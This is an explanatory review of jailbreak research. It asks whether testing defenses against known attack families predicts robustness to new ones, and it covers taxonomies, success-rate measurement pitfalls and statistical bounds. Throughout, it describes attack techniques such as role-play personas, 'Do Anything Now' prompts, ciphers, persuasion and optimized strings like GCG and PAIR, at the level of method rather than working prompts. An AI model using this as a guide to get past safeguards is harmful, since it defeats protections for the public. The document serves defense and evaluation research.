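# Does covering known jailbreak categories predict robustness to new kinds of attack?

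## Jailbreaks, defenses and what a coverage claim says

A jailbreak is user input that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards are meant to block, such as directions for making a weapon. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to decline such requests, and many add separate programs that screen the conversation. Developers and outside testers also red-team these systems, which means attacking them with the owner's consent to find weaknesses.

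Testers usually sort known attacks into attack families, which are groups that share a working principle. Many taxonomies include role-play and requests written in cipher as families. Coverage is the share of a taxonomy's families on which a developer trained or tested a defense. Published results typically report wide coverage and few successful attacks. It is much harder to say whether such results hold for a kind of attack that nobody had listed, partly because "unseen" and "predicts" each have several meanings in this literature.

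### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

*SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), defines a jailbreak formally. An attacker takes a harmful request P that the model would normally refuse and applies a transformation T to produce a new prompt, T(P). The jailbreak succeeds if a human or automated judge finds that the model's response fulfils the intent of P. The judge compares the response with P rather than T(P) because the transformation may have made the original wording unrecognisable.

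Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking in who attacks and, usually, who is harmed. Someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against its user's wishes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, which defeat the model designer's intent, from prompt injections, which defeat the user's. A jailbreak usually yields content that could harm the public, while an injection may leak one person's private data or delete that person's files.

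The term "prompt injection" is often used more loosely than this. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls the hidden-instruction attack "indirect" prompt injection, and uses "direct" prompt injection for cases where users override an application's instructions with their own text. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of prompt injection, adopts that broader sense and concludes that prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap without either containing the other. For example, talking a support bot into recommending a competitor is prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the application's rules. If someone coaxes forbidden content out of a model with no application around it, that is only a jailbreak, because it overrides the model's training and not any instructions. One text can also do both. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes an injection that delivers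 the attacker's text to the model, where a jailbreak within that text then gets the model to do things it would otherwise refuse.

Research on jailbreaks and research on prompt injections share many methods. Damianakis and Psounis list techniques that jailbreak researchers described first and that also appear in injections, including invented personas and strings of meaningless characters. Nasr and colleagues used one set of search methods to attack 12 defenses, some built against jailbreaks and some against injections. But evidence about one problem does not automatically apply to the other. Many of the successful injections in that study contained nothing that looked harmful, whereas a jailbreak has to produce forbidden content, which a defense can look for.

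### How the defenses work

The easiest defense is to add a reminder of what to refuse to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Developers either write this reminder by hand or use an optimization program to search for the wording that best blocks a collection of known attacks.

In safety training, developers adjust a model's parameters using examples of good refusals, and often examples of attacks, until it declines harmful requests without a reminder. Xu and colleagues class 7 of the 20 defenses in their survey as fine-tuning of this kind. It adds little computation when the model runs, but developers must repeat it for every new model. Nasr and colleagues state its underlying premise, which is that training on a diverse set of attacks will generalize to unseen ones.

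A detector is a separate classifier that reads a model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and flags attacks. It typically computes a score, and if the score exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the exchange or substitutes a refusal. Developers can add a detector without retraining the model, and can retrain the detector alone when a new attack appears. A few other defenses steer the choice of words while the model is writing, or run several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combine the answers.

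Known attacks enter most of these designs twice, once when developers build the defense and again when they measure it.

### Attack success rates and false alarms

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden result, with each attempt scored as a success or a failure. Xu and colleagues counted 20 of 28 earlier studies that evaluated attacks by this rate alone.

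Papers often report a different quantity under the same name. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that most published rates give the share of forbidden *requests* for which an attack succeeded, and that papers differ in how many tries each request gets. They reexamined a comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. The higher rate counted a request as a success if any of 392 responses succeeded, while the lower rate used one response per request. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%.

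How success is judged matters just as much. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks against three small models with publicly downloadable weights. Translating requests into less common languages scored 96.0% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model graded whether the answers were specific and convincing. On one model, 31 of the 50 answers selected for review had only translated the request back into English. Changing the number and arrangement of tries moved a rewriting attack from 32 percentage points ahead of a fictional-scenario attack to 50 points behind it.

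A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still distort a comparison between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge tends to miss successes on one system and to count failures as successes on the other, the measured rates can be 46% and 60%.

When a detector guards a model, an attack has to beat both. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) multiplies the success rate against the unguarded model by the share of attacks the detector misses. If half of attacks work on the unguarded model and the detector catches 90% of attempts, the estimated success rate is 5%. This estimate is exact only if the detector catches attacks that would work on the unguarded model as often as those that would fail.

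A system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without a measure of how often the system refuses harmless requests. For a detector, this measure is the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that it flags. At a rate of 1%, a service that handles a million harmless requests a day blocks 10,000 of them. The result also depends on which harmless requests are tested. Tests of over-refusal typically use harmless requests that sound dangerous. *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defense that rescales selected components inside the model, let 98.52% of ordinary harmless requests pass in one version but had an over-refusal rate of 10.32%.

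It also matters whether the attacks were written for the defense being tested. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks that predates the defense or takes no account of it. An adaptive attack is developed against that specific defense, using feedback from it, and can succeed even when every attack in a static test fails.

### Three degrees of novelty

Suppose developers have trained a defense on role-play attacks. A *new example* puts a different forbidden request into a role-play script that the developers already had. A *new variant* uses the same principle in a different way, for instance with a script that is structured differently. A *new family* works on a principle that appears nowhere in the training material. Researchers who call a defense robust to unseen attacks may mean any of these.

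In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) compared the two milder degrees, new examples of known strategies and altered versions of them. They took one successful attack from each of six strategies, had a language model generate many imitations, and trained an input detector on the results. The attack success rate fell more than 240-fold for new examples of the six strategies and more than 15-fold for altered versions, such as a cipher attack that switched to another cipher. Both are large improvements, but the benefit was much smaller for attacks that differed even modestly from the training examples, and the experiment did not test any family of attacks that was missing from the training.

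Variants of the same attack can differ widely in how often they succeed. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 36 versions of an attack that hides requests in a code taught to the model during the conversation. The best version succeeded on 81% of 100 requests, about five times the typical rate, and every request succeeded with at least one version. A tester who tries one version and counts the whole family as covered could therefore get a very different success rate depending on the version chosen. *AutoRAS* (2026), which designs teams of cooperating AI agents, uses "unseen" to mean stronger variants of attacks from existing benchmarks. Its score under attack on one question set fell only from 82.35 to 81.17, but this is evidence about variants, not new families.

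Other papers use "unseen" in a stronger sense. *AttentionSwitch* tests a defense on "unseen attack families" after training on data that included plainly worded harmful requests but no human-written jailbreak templates or machine-optimized strings. The defense rejected 96.44% of attacks on average, compared with 96.58% after training on all three groups. This is a held-out test, meaning that developers kept the tested dataset or attack family out of training. "Held-out" can also refer to new samples from familiar datasets. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found that a detector scored 0.997 on such samples and 0.912 on datasets it had never seen, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

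*Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) breaks attacks down into basic operations on a request. It counts an attack as unseen if it uses operations outside a predefined set, and separately tests new combinations of operations. Taxonomies differ, so a new combination may count as a variant of a known family in one and as a new family in another.

A held-out family is also new only to the defense, because the designers knew of it and could read about it while making their choices. After release, attacks may be new to the designers too. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) observe that developers calibrate defenses on a fixed set of known methods while new methods keep appearing, and that detectors perform worse on the new ones. They propose a statistical alarm that signals when a stream of attack prompts resembles no known source. Such an alarm would be of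 little use if performance on known families reliably predicted performance on new ones.

### What a test score could predict

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate for a wider population, like a survival rate in a drug trial. For jailbreaks, that population depends on what counts as success, which requests matter and what the attacker may do. A coverage claim adds a list of attack families to these conditions. One might want at least three things from the resulting number.

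The attack success rate measured on known jailbreaks might predict robustness in three senses. It might match the success rate that attackers later achieve, which requires the test to resemble later attacks in its mix of families and number of tries. It might rank defenses correctly, so that the one with the lower rate also does better in use, even if the rates themselves are wrong. Or it might bound the worst case, meaning that no attacker will do much better than the test did. Nasr and colleagues hold that this last sense is the one that matters for security, and that a test can never establish it, only fail to find a break. NIST similarly warns that evaluations describe a model at one moment and may understate what people with more time, resources or luck can achieve.

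A made-up case shows how much these senses can differ. A taxonomy lists nine families of jailbreaks, and a defense stops 99% of attempts in each. Coverage of the list is complete and the average attack success rate across it is 1%, but a tenth family outside the list succeeds 60% of the time.

If an attacker tries each of the nine listed families once and the attempts are independent, the probability that all nine fail is 0.99^9, or 0.914, so the attacker succeeds 8.6% of the time. Adding one attempt from the tenth family, which fails with probability 0.4, lowers the chance that every attempt fails to 0.365 and raises the attacker's success rate to 63.5%.

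Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are easier to jailbreak than others by any method, but the conclusion hardly depends on independence. With the same success rates and any pattern of dependence, the attacker with nine families succeeds between 1% and 9% of the time, and the attacker with ten succeeds between 60% and 69% of the time.

The score of 1% predicts later success rates only while attackers keep to the listed families. If one attempt in twenty comes from the tenth family, the overall rate is about 4%; if half do, it is 30.5%. The score can also rank defenses in the wrong order. A rival defense that lets through 3% of attempts in each listed family and 10% in the tenth would score three times worse on the list. But an attacker who tries each of the ten families once would have a 31.6% chance of getting through it, about half the chance of getting through the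 first defense. The score also fails as an upper bound, because the tenth family's success rate is 60%, sixty times higher. This error is most serious if the tenth family contains a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden requests, because one person can find it and everyone else can copy it.

Measured results can be lopsided too. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models and had a language model grade the answers. Against Llama 2, the attacks succeeded on an average of 10% of requests, but three never worked and the fictional-scenario attack worked on 30%. Success also depends on the model. An attack based on persuasion succeeded on 22% of requests against Llama 2 and on every request against Vicuna. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt 30 published attacks and ran them under the same conditions against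 10 models, likewise reports that the attacks a model is open to depend on the model. All of these attacks were already public, so the results do not measure robustness to new ones, but they do show how little an average can reveal about an attack it leaves out. Without the fictional-scenario attack, the average against Llama 2 would have been about 7%, with no sign that a missing attack works on 30% of requests.

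## How jailbreak taxonomies are built

Whether an attack counts as missing from a list depends on how someone drew up the list, and the field has no standard method for drawing one up. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, complains that organizations test different collections of attacks without stating what belongs in them, which makes coverage claims hard to justify to an auditor. Researchers have published many taxonomies since 2023, and they disagree mostly about whether to define an attack by the weakness in training it exploits, the level of language it manipulates, the way someone produces it, or the harm the attacker wants.

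### Four principles of classification

Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023 that safety training fails for two reasons. Developers train a model on a huge body of general text, then on a much smaller set of examples that teach it to be helpful and harmless. In *competing objectives*, a prompt makes these two goals conflict, and the model favors helpfulness. In *mismatched generalization*, the model can interpret an input that the safety examples never covered, such as a request in a rare language or a cipher.

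*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) keeps both reasons and adds a third, lack of robustness. In this case, the safety examples include similar harmful requests, but too few, so a small change to the input can make the model comply. A fourth category covers attacks that combine at least two of the others.

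Peláez-González and colleagues worked out their categories before sorting any attacks. They give each possible response one score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and another for harmfulness, and the categories correspond to regions of the training data. Competing objectives, for example, is the region where the helpful and harmful examples overlap. A scheme derived from theory can include types of attack that have no known examples. In this case, the researchers knew of no published attack that used competing objectives through images. The approach's weakness is that it sorts attacks by an explanation of why they work, which the researchers concede is not yet well understood.

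Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023), in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, considered earlier groupings ad hoc and thought it impossible to enumerate every technique. They borrowed the levels of linguistic analysis instead:

- *Orthographic* attacks change the script, spelling or encoding.
- *Lexical* attacks depend on particular words or strings.
- *Morpho-syntactic* attacks exploit sentence structure, for instance with an unfinished sentence that the model will complete.
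- *Semantic* attacks work through meaning, as when a prompt contains misleading examples.
- *Pragmatic* attacks rely on context beyond the literal meaning, as persuasion and role-play do.

Rao and colleagues separately classify jailbreaks by the attacker's intent, which may be to leak information, produce unacceptable content or make the system perform badly. They use "jailbreak" for any malicious text that diverts an application from its developers' purpose, so some of their examples are what NIST calls direct prompt injection.

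The third principle is to classify jailbreaks by how the prompt is produced rather than by what it says. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), later renamed *JailbreakRadar*, sorts 17 methods into six categories according to whether they alter the forbidden request and, if so, how they generate the altered version. Three human-based methods use prompts that people wrote and shared online. Four obfuscation-based methods encode, translate or break up the request. Three heuristic methods mutate existing jailbreaks by random search or genetic algorithms, and four feedback-based methods repeatedly revise a prompt in response to signals from a model. Two fine-tuning methods train a separate model to write attacks. The one parameter-based method leaves the request alone and changes the settings by which the model chooses its words.

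Xu and colleagues sort 34 methods into seven types by what they call the dominant mechanism, though they acknowledge that some methods could plausibly fit several types. Some types again describe how an attack is produced, such as by using another language model to write the prompts or by exploiting the probabilities that the target model assigns to words. Others describe the attack's content or form, such as human-designed strategies and conversations that escalate over several turns.

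Finally, researchers can sort jailbreaks by harm. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) use 14 categories of cyberattack, such as phishing and malware. They had six language models label 125 plainly worded harmful requests by majority vote, then combined each request with each of 912 jailbreak strategies to make 114,000 prompts. Each prompt keeps the label of its original request regardless of strategy, so the label gives no information about technique. Role-play was among the most common tactics in every category they analyzed. A developer could therefore cover all 14 harms while testing only one kind of jailbreak. Both Rao and colleagues and MLCommons avoid this by treating harm and technique as independent.

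### Lists from papers and lists from observed attacks

Most of the 17 methods that Chu and colleagues classify are research tools with public code, and nine use automated search or a trained attack generator. Xu and colleagues, who also worked from the literature, found that most attacks since 2023 belong to three of their seven types: attacks that exploit word probabilities, attacks that use human-designed strategies and attacks that use another language model. These proportions describe what researchers publish, which may differ greatly from what people type into a chatbot.

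In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) began with categories from the literature and refined them by watching people attack a model. They gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. A few of the students' nine tasks were to extract a secret word or the system prompt, which is not usually considered a jailbreak. The exercise produced 1,364 conversations, and the attack succeeded in 185 of them.

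The resulting taxonomy has seven families: impersonation and fiction, privilege escalation (claiming special authority), persuasion, cognitive overload, encoding and obfuscation, conflicting goals, and data poisoning. Data poisoning usually means tampering with training data, but here it means filling the conversation with false premises, bad examples or gradually escalating requests. Impersonation and fiction appeared in 51% of conversations. Only 4% relied mainly on strings that other researchers had found by automated search, partly because the students had no time or computing resources to run such searches themselves.

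An earlier ontology came from HackAPrompt, a public contest that collected about 600,000 adversarial prompts. Giarrusso and colleagues call it a key foundation and credit it with techniques such as burying a request in a very long prompt. But they judge that no previous taxonomy, including HackAPrompt's, covers the full range of strategies people use.

Observed attacks also depend heavily on the attacker and the target. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of which came from experienced red-teamers attacking safeguards on deployed models. Ciphers appear in 19 of the 28 (68%). Among the Rome students, encoding and obfuscation appeared in 10% of conversations and had the lowest success rate of the seven families, at 9.4%. One possible reason is that a cipher helps against a detector that scans the text, while a small model with no detector may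 fail to decode the message. Neither collection is a random sample of real misuse, but a developer who weighted a test by how often the students used each technique would have given little weight to ciphers, the most common technique in the expert collection.

MLCommons built its jailbreak taxonomy from the literature and other sources. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) warn that well-publicized styles of attack dominate existing test sets and that developers may overfit to them. They drafted a hierarchy from general principles, then alternated between refining it against collected attacks and returning to the principles until the structure stopped changing. The hierarchy has four families, eight categories and 17 specific mechanisms. It covers only single-message attacks and leaves out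 escalating conversations and prompt injection through outside material.

### Attacks that fit several categories

The MLCommons taxonomy assigns every attack to exactly one mechanism. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues argue that when categories overlap, annotators agree less often and organizations cannot compare their results. Using a single label makes it possible to count attacks by mechanism, but it leaves out anything else the attack does.

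Giarrusso and colleagues instead let annotators apply as many labels as they needed. Their counts add up to 2,296 family labels for 1,364 conversations, or about 1.7 each. The technique students most often used alone was presenting a request as research or some other harmless activity. It appeared alone in 51 conversations and with other techniques in 240. "Do Anything Now" prompts, which tell a model to play an unrestricted character, combine a fictional frame with conflicting goals and so belong to two of the seven families.

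Ambiguity also affects schemes whose categories look quite separate. When Rao and colleagues re-sorted the techniques that Wei and colleagues had described, they listed requests for poems and instructions about writing style under both orthographic and pragmatic attacks. Chu and colleagues classify as obfuscation a method that combines an encoding with two tricks that don't conceal anything.

Figures on agreement between annotators are scarce, and the most detailed ones concern harms. Hossain and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several annotators, with 0 meaning the level expected by chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Kappa for the six language models was 0.053 overall, but within individual categories it ranged from 0.37 for malware to about 0.80 for backdoors and password cracking. Hossain and colleagues attribute the low overall figure to the number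 of categories and to a conservative scoring method that counts each label only as agreeing or disagreeing with the majority.

Two human experts then labeled 300 of the prompts and chose the same category for 72.6% of them, but for only 29.5% of those in the social engineering category. For attacks through USB devices, the experts agreed with each other 97.2% of the time and the models agreed fairly well among themselves, with a kappa of 0.65, but the models' majority label never matched either expert's. High agreement among automated labelers is therefore weak evidence that the labels are right.

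The closest figure for techniques comes from Giarrusso and colleagues, who asked GPT-5 to name the techniques in successful attacks. With the taxonomy in its instructions, GPT-5 found on average 26% of the families that human annotators had marked, up from 22% without it. This compares one model with one set of human labels, so it does not measure how often two people would agree. But a developer who uses a language model to sort attacks into families could get quite different families from those a human annotator would mark. Chu and colleagues report strong agreement among three human annotators, 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but those annotators judged whether an attack had worked, not what type it was.

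### When an attack counts as unseen

Suppose a user asks a model to play a character who ignores all rules, and to answer a harmful request as that character. The four principles classify this role-play prompt very differently. The table shows the category each principle assigns to it and some of the other attacks in that category.

| Principle | Category of the role-play prompt | Other attacks in that category |
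|---|---|---|
| Training failure | Competing objectives | Persuasion; prompts with many examples of a model complying |
| Level of language | Pragmatic | Persuasion; repeated pleading; one task disguised as another |
| Way of generating | Human-based, if a person wrote it | Other prompts that people wrote and shared |
| Harm sought | Whatever harm the request concerns | Every other technique aimed at that harm |

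Suppose researchers train a defense on role-play and test it on persuasion. If attacks are sorted by training failure or level of language, persuasion belongs to a family the defense was trained on. The same is true in the taxonomy of Xu and colleagues, who class both as human-designed strategies. Giarrusso and colleagues treat persuasion as a separate family, so under their taxonomy the experiment tests the defense on an unseen family. The attacks and the success rate are the same, but a reader would draw a much stronger conclusion if told that the family was unseen.

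Automated attacks cause the same problem, even in taxonomies that sort attacks by how they are produced. GCG finds a string of characters that makes a model comply by using the model's gradients, which indicate how a change in the input would affect the output. AutoDAN evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites a prompt after seeing the target's replies, and GPTFuzzer mutates templates that people wrote. The table includes the schemes of Chu and Xu and a third from *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a review since updated to cover research through 2026.

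| Attack | Chu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Peng, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Feedback-based | Probability-based | Optimization-based |
| AutoDAN | Heuristic | Probability-based | Optimization-based |
| PAIR | Feedback-based | Written by a language model | Optimization-based |
| GPTFuzzer | Heuristic | Template-based | Optimization-based |

Four attacks make six pairs, each of which could serve as a small held-out test. The paired attacks belong to different families in four pairs under the first scheme, five under the second and none under the third. The first two schemes classify half the pairs differently. For example, training on GCG and testing on AutoDAN involves a new family under Chu and colleagues' scheme but a familiar one under Xu and colleagues', and the reverse is true for GCG and PAIR.

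Sorting attacks by how they were produced has another drawback for evaluating detectors, whose input doesn't include that information. Chu and colleagues put GCG, which typically produces gibberish, in the same category as PAIR, which produces fluent sentences. They also classify a popular persona prompt as human-based, but as fine-tuning-based once they have rewritten it with a template from MasterKey, a system that trains a model to improve jailbreaks. A researcher who held out the fine-tuning category could therefore have nearly the same persona in the training and test data, yet report the result as performance on an unseen family.

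Coverage also depends on which level of the taxonomy is counted. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) ran 12 attacks drawn from papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. The attacks covered all eight of the taxonomy's categories. Because each attack belongs to a single mechanism, they could cover at most 12 of the 17 mechanisms, or 71%. The team left one attack out of the results because of a problem with the automated judge, so the results cover at most 11 mechanisms, or 65%. The paper explicitly limits its coverage claim to categories, but a summary that reported only "full coverage" would hide the gap.

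Researchers could make a held-out result depend less on one author's category boundaries by removing from the training data every attack that shares a category with the test attack under any of several schemes. If the test attack were GCG, they would remove PAIR under the first scheme, AutoDAN under the second, and all the other optimization-based attacks under the third. The result would be harder to dispute, but there would be much less data to train on. An easier option is to publish results for each attack, so that readers can regroup them.

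### Do new attacks recombine old ones?

If new jailbreaks mostly rearrange known techniques, a list of techniques could remain nearly complete even as the number of attacks grows without limit. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), a test of commercial models by the research organization FAR.AI, builds attacks by combining components from a list of 67, which it calls primitives. Twenty-three are core strategies that can carry a harmful request by themselves, 21 are additions such as an appeal to false authority, 17 transform the text or convert it to another medium, and six are follow-up messages.

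A few dozen components can be combined into a very large number of attacks. With one core strategy, any selection of the 21 additions and at most one transformation, there are 23 × 2^21 × 18, or about 870 million, combinations before follow-ups. Some of these make no sense, but Timm and colleagues still count more than 100 million valid variants. They adapt published attacks rather than copy them because they reason that providers block widely shared prompts, while the underlying mechanism still works in a new form. Attacks in other collections also combine techniques. Most of the Rome conversations have more than one technique label, and some of the expert jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* use several strategies together.

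Timm and colleagues also compared random combinations of their components with combinations chosen by experts. The experts' attacks succeeded more often, but both kinds worked best on largely the same pairings of a model with a type of dangerous request. Across ten such pairings, the two sets of success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. They conclude that expertise made attacks on known weak points more effective but did not uncover different ones. However, the experts chose from the same 67 components, so the comparison could not have revealed a technique outside the list. Timm and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive, and they excluded attacks that repeatedly adapt to a live target.

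The argument against treating new attacks as recombinations of old ones is that new capabilities give attackers new things to exploit. In 2024, Chu and colleagues believed their six categories could cover most current attacks. Peng, Chen and colleagues later reworked that scheme and added two families, one for attacks that exploit a model's step-by-step reasoning and one for attacks by autonomous AI agents. They describe the change as a paradigm shift.

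A new category in a review is weak evidence of a new principle. An autonomous agent is a new kind of attacker, but it may well use ordinary persuasion. Its attack would then be new if attacks are classified by how they are produced, but not if they are classified by level of language. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying, is also disputed. It could be called a new attack because it became practical only when models could read very long inputs. It could also be called an old attack with more examples, since Peláez-González and colleagues group it with attacks that use just a few examples, which already fit into Rao and colleagues' 2023 taxonomy.

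*Beyond Surface-Level Detection* has an explicit rule for such cases. A language model compares a candidate operation with those already on the list and calls the candidate new only if the model cannot reasonably map it to any of them. The outcome depends on how broad the entries are. An entry such as "makes the request seem legitimate" would cover role-play, persuasion, false authority and almost any technique invented later. With entries that broad, the recombination view is true by definition and useless for building a test.

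To find out which view is right, researchers would need to freeze a list on some date, detailed enough for another team to build attacks from, and then collect successful jailbreaks from people who had not consulted it. Several annotators would separately break each attack down into listed components. If the recombination view is correct, the annotators should mostly agree, attacks rebuilt from the listed components should work about as well as the originals, and additions to the list should become rarer over time. Attacks would support the opposite view if they had a part that nobody could match to the list and stopped working when testers replaced that part with any listed components. If such attacks appeared mainly after models gained a new ability, that would support the idea that capabilities create new families.

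A defense trained on every component could still be unsafe, even if the evidence for recombination were strong. It might recognize a persona and a cipher separately but miss them together, which is why Timm and colleagues advise developers to test combinations. Researchers can measure this by holding combinations out of training. A developer who tried one attack per component could report complete coverage of the 67 components after testing only 67 of more than 100 million possible variants.

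## What theory says about attacks missing from a list

Statistical theory gives the conditions under which the average attack success rate on held-out families is a justified forecast for the next family that someone invents. Separately, some theorists try to prove that certain defenses must fail on some input, however well they score in tests.

### When a held-out average is a fair estimate

Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, study classifiers that must work on a kind of data absent from their training. In their motivating example, experts have labeled the cells in blood samples from earlier patients, and a laboratory wants to label a new patient's cells automatically. They assume that all patients, including the new one, are independent random draws from one population, and that the cells measured from each patient are a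 random sample of that patient's cells.

For jailbreaks, families correspond to patients and individual attacks to cells. If the next family comes from the same source as the tested ones, the held-out average gives an estimate for it that is correct on average over many repetitions, though any single estimate can still be far off.

Collecting more attacks from the same families does little to fix this. Blanchard and colleagues bound the gap between a classifier's average error on the training tasks and its expected error on a new task. Part of their bound shrinks only as the number of tasks N grows, in proportion to 1/√N, however many examples each task has. If success rates vary between families with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an average over 12 families has a standard error of at least 20/√12, or 5.8 points. Halving that takes 48 families.

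A perfect result on a few attack families is also consistent with a high failure rate on new ones. Suppose a defense blocks all of 12 held-out families, and let p be the share of new families that would get through. The probability of drawing 12 blocked families in a row is (1 − p)^12, which falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22%. This is the 95% upper confidence bound on p, so the result is consistent with one new family in five getting through. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 families without a failure, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

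Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial records no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of such trials, warns against concluding that the treatment is harmless. It recommends the "rule of three", which puts the upper bound on the rate of side effects at 3/n for samples larger than 30. Twelve families are too few for this rule, which would give 25%, so the exact formula is better.

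Few taxonomies have 59 families. A developer could split each of 12 families into five variants and report 60 successes, for an apparent bound of 4.9%. But the formula assumes independent results. The more the variants of a family succeed or fail together, the less information the 60 results add to the original 12.

### Estimating how much is unseen

The 22% bound counts every family equally, whether one attacker uses it or thousands do. A developer may also want to know what share of *attacks* will come from families nobody has recorded. Statisticians call this share the missing mass, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines as the total probability of everything absent from a sample.

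The standard estimate of the chance that the next attack comes from an unseen family is the number of families seen exactly once, divided by the number of attacks in the sample. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) traces it to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's work on German Enigma ciphers. If one attack is removed from the sample, its family will be missing from the rest only if it occurred exactly once. The estimate is therefore the share of attacks in the sample whose family would have been new, given all the others.

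Suppose a developer records 1,000 successful attacks, of which 12 belong to families seen only once. The Good-Turing estimate is that 12/1,000, or 1.2%, of future successes will come from unseen families. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimator's worst-case squared error at about 0.6/n, where n is the number of recorded attacks. For 1,000 attacks, that means a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points. The worst case occurs when families seen only once or twice make up a large part of the sample, so the error in this example should be smaller.

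An unseen share of 1.2% matters more as the defense improves. If the developer blocks the families that account for 95% of all successes, 50 of every 1,000 attacks that would have succeeded still do. About 12 of those 50 come from unseen families, so the unseen share rises to 24% without any attacker changing tactics. If the developer blocks every recorded family, all the remaining successes come from unseen families.

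The estimate also depends on how the attacks are grouped into families. Merging the 12 rare families into larger ones would reduce it to zero, even though the attacks would be the same.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the method to a similar problem in fuzzing, where a program generates huge numbers of inputs to expose flaws in other software. He treats each input as an animal caught in a survey and each behavior it triggers as a species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if a fuzzer has found no error so far, the Good-Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the probability that its next input will expose one.

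Böhme tested the approach on six programs, for a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing. The fuzzer chose new inputs partly from earlier results, which violates the assumption of independent draws. The estimates still had reasonably low bias and improved as inputs accumulated, so using feedback does not automatically ruin them. However, they predict what the same fuzzer would find if it kept running on the same program, and are little help in predicting what a different attacker would find.

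### Attackers who choose their methods

Attackers can change their methods when a defense blocks them. In the example above, the defense stops 950 of every 1,000 attacks that used to succeed. Suppose that one in ten of the blocked attackers then copies a working method from an unseen family. This adds 95 successes to the remaining 50, for a total of 145. Unseen families now account for 107 of those, or 74%, and the defense has lowered successes by 85.5% instead of 95%.

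Attackers can also try several new families and keep whichever works, as in the earlier example with ten families. If only 5% of new families would get through, an attacker who tries 14 of them, drawn independently, has a 51% chance of finding at least one that works.

The tested families and the later ones also tend to come from different sources. Testers mostly choose families that researchers have published, while an attacker who faces a finished defense has a reason to look for whatever its developers left out, so the held-out average will tend to overstate robustness. The error may be small for casual users, who often give up or repeat a method that no longer works.

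### Moving a classifier to new data

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, do without the assumption that new data come from the same source as the old. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on one group's email and then used by someone else. For a classifier h trained on a source distribution S, they bound the error on a target distribution T. With probability at least 1 − δ,

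ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d̂ + 4√[(2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′] + λ.

For a jailbreak detector, S might be an equal mix of harmless requests and known attacks, and T the same harmless requests mixed with attacks from a new family. The terms on the right are:

- **Source error, ε_S(h).** This is the detector's error rate on the familiar mix, counting both missed attacks and false alarms.
- **Divergence, d̂.** Take any two classifiers of the same general type as the detector and compare how often they disagree on samples from S and from T. The divergence is twice the largest difference that any pair can produce, and ranges from 0 to 2.
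- **Sampling allowance.** The square-root term covers the error in estimating the divergence from m′ unlabeled samples of each distribution. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the type of classifier is.
- **Joint error, λ.** This is the sum of the errors on S and T made by the single classifier that does best on both together.

A score on known attacks measures only the first term. The second can be very large if the new family looks different from the known ones. For example, a simple classifier could probably tell role-play prompts from cipher text almost every time, which would push the divergence towards its maximum and the error bound towards 100% or more. The detector might still work on the new family, but the theorem would no longer give any assurance of that.

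The sampling allowance is also large in practice. With 10,000 samples of each kind and 95% confidence, it comes to 57 percentage points even when the VC dimension is only 10. Detectors built on language models are far more flexible than that, so the formula is more useful for showing which factors matter than for calculating a guarantee.

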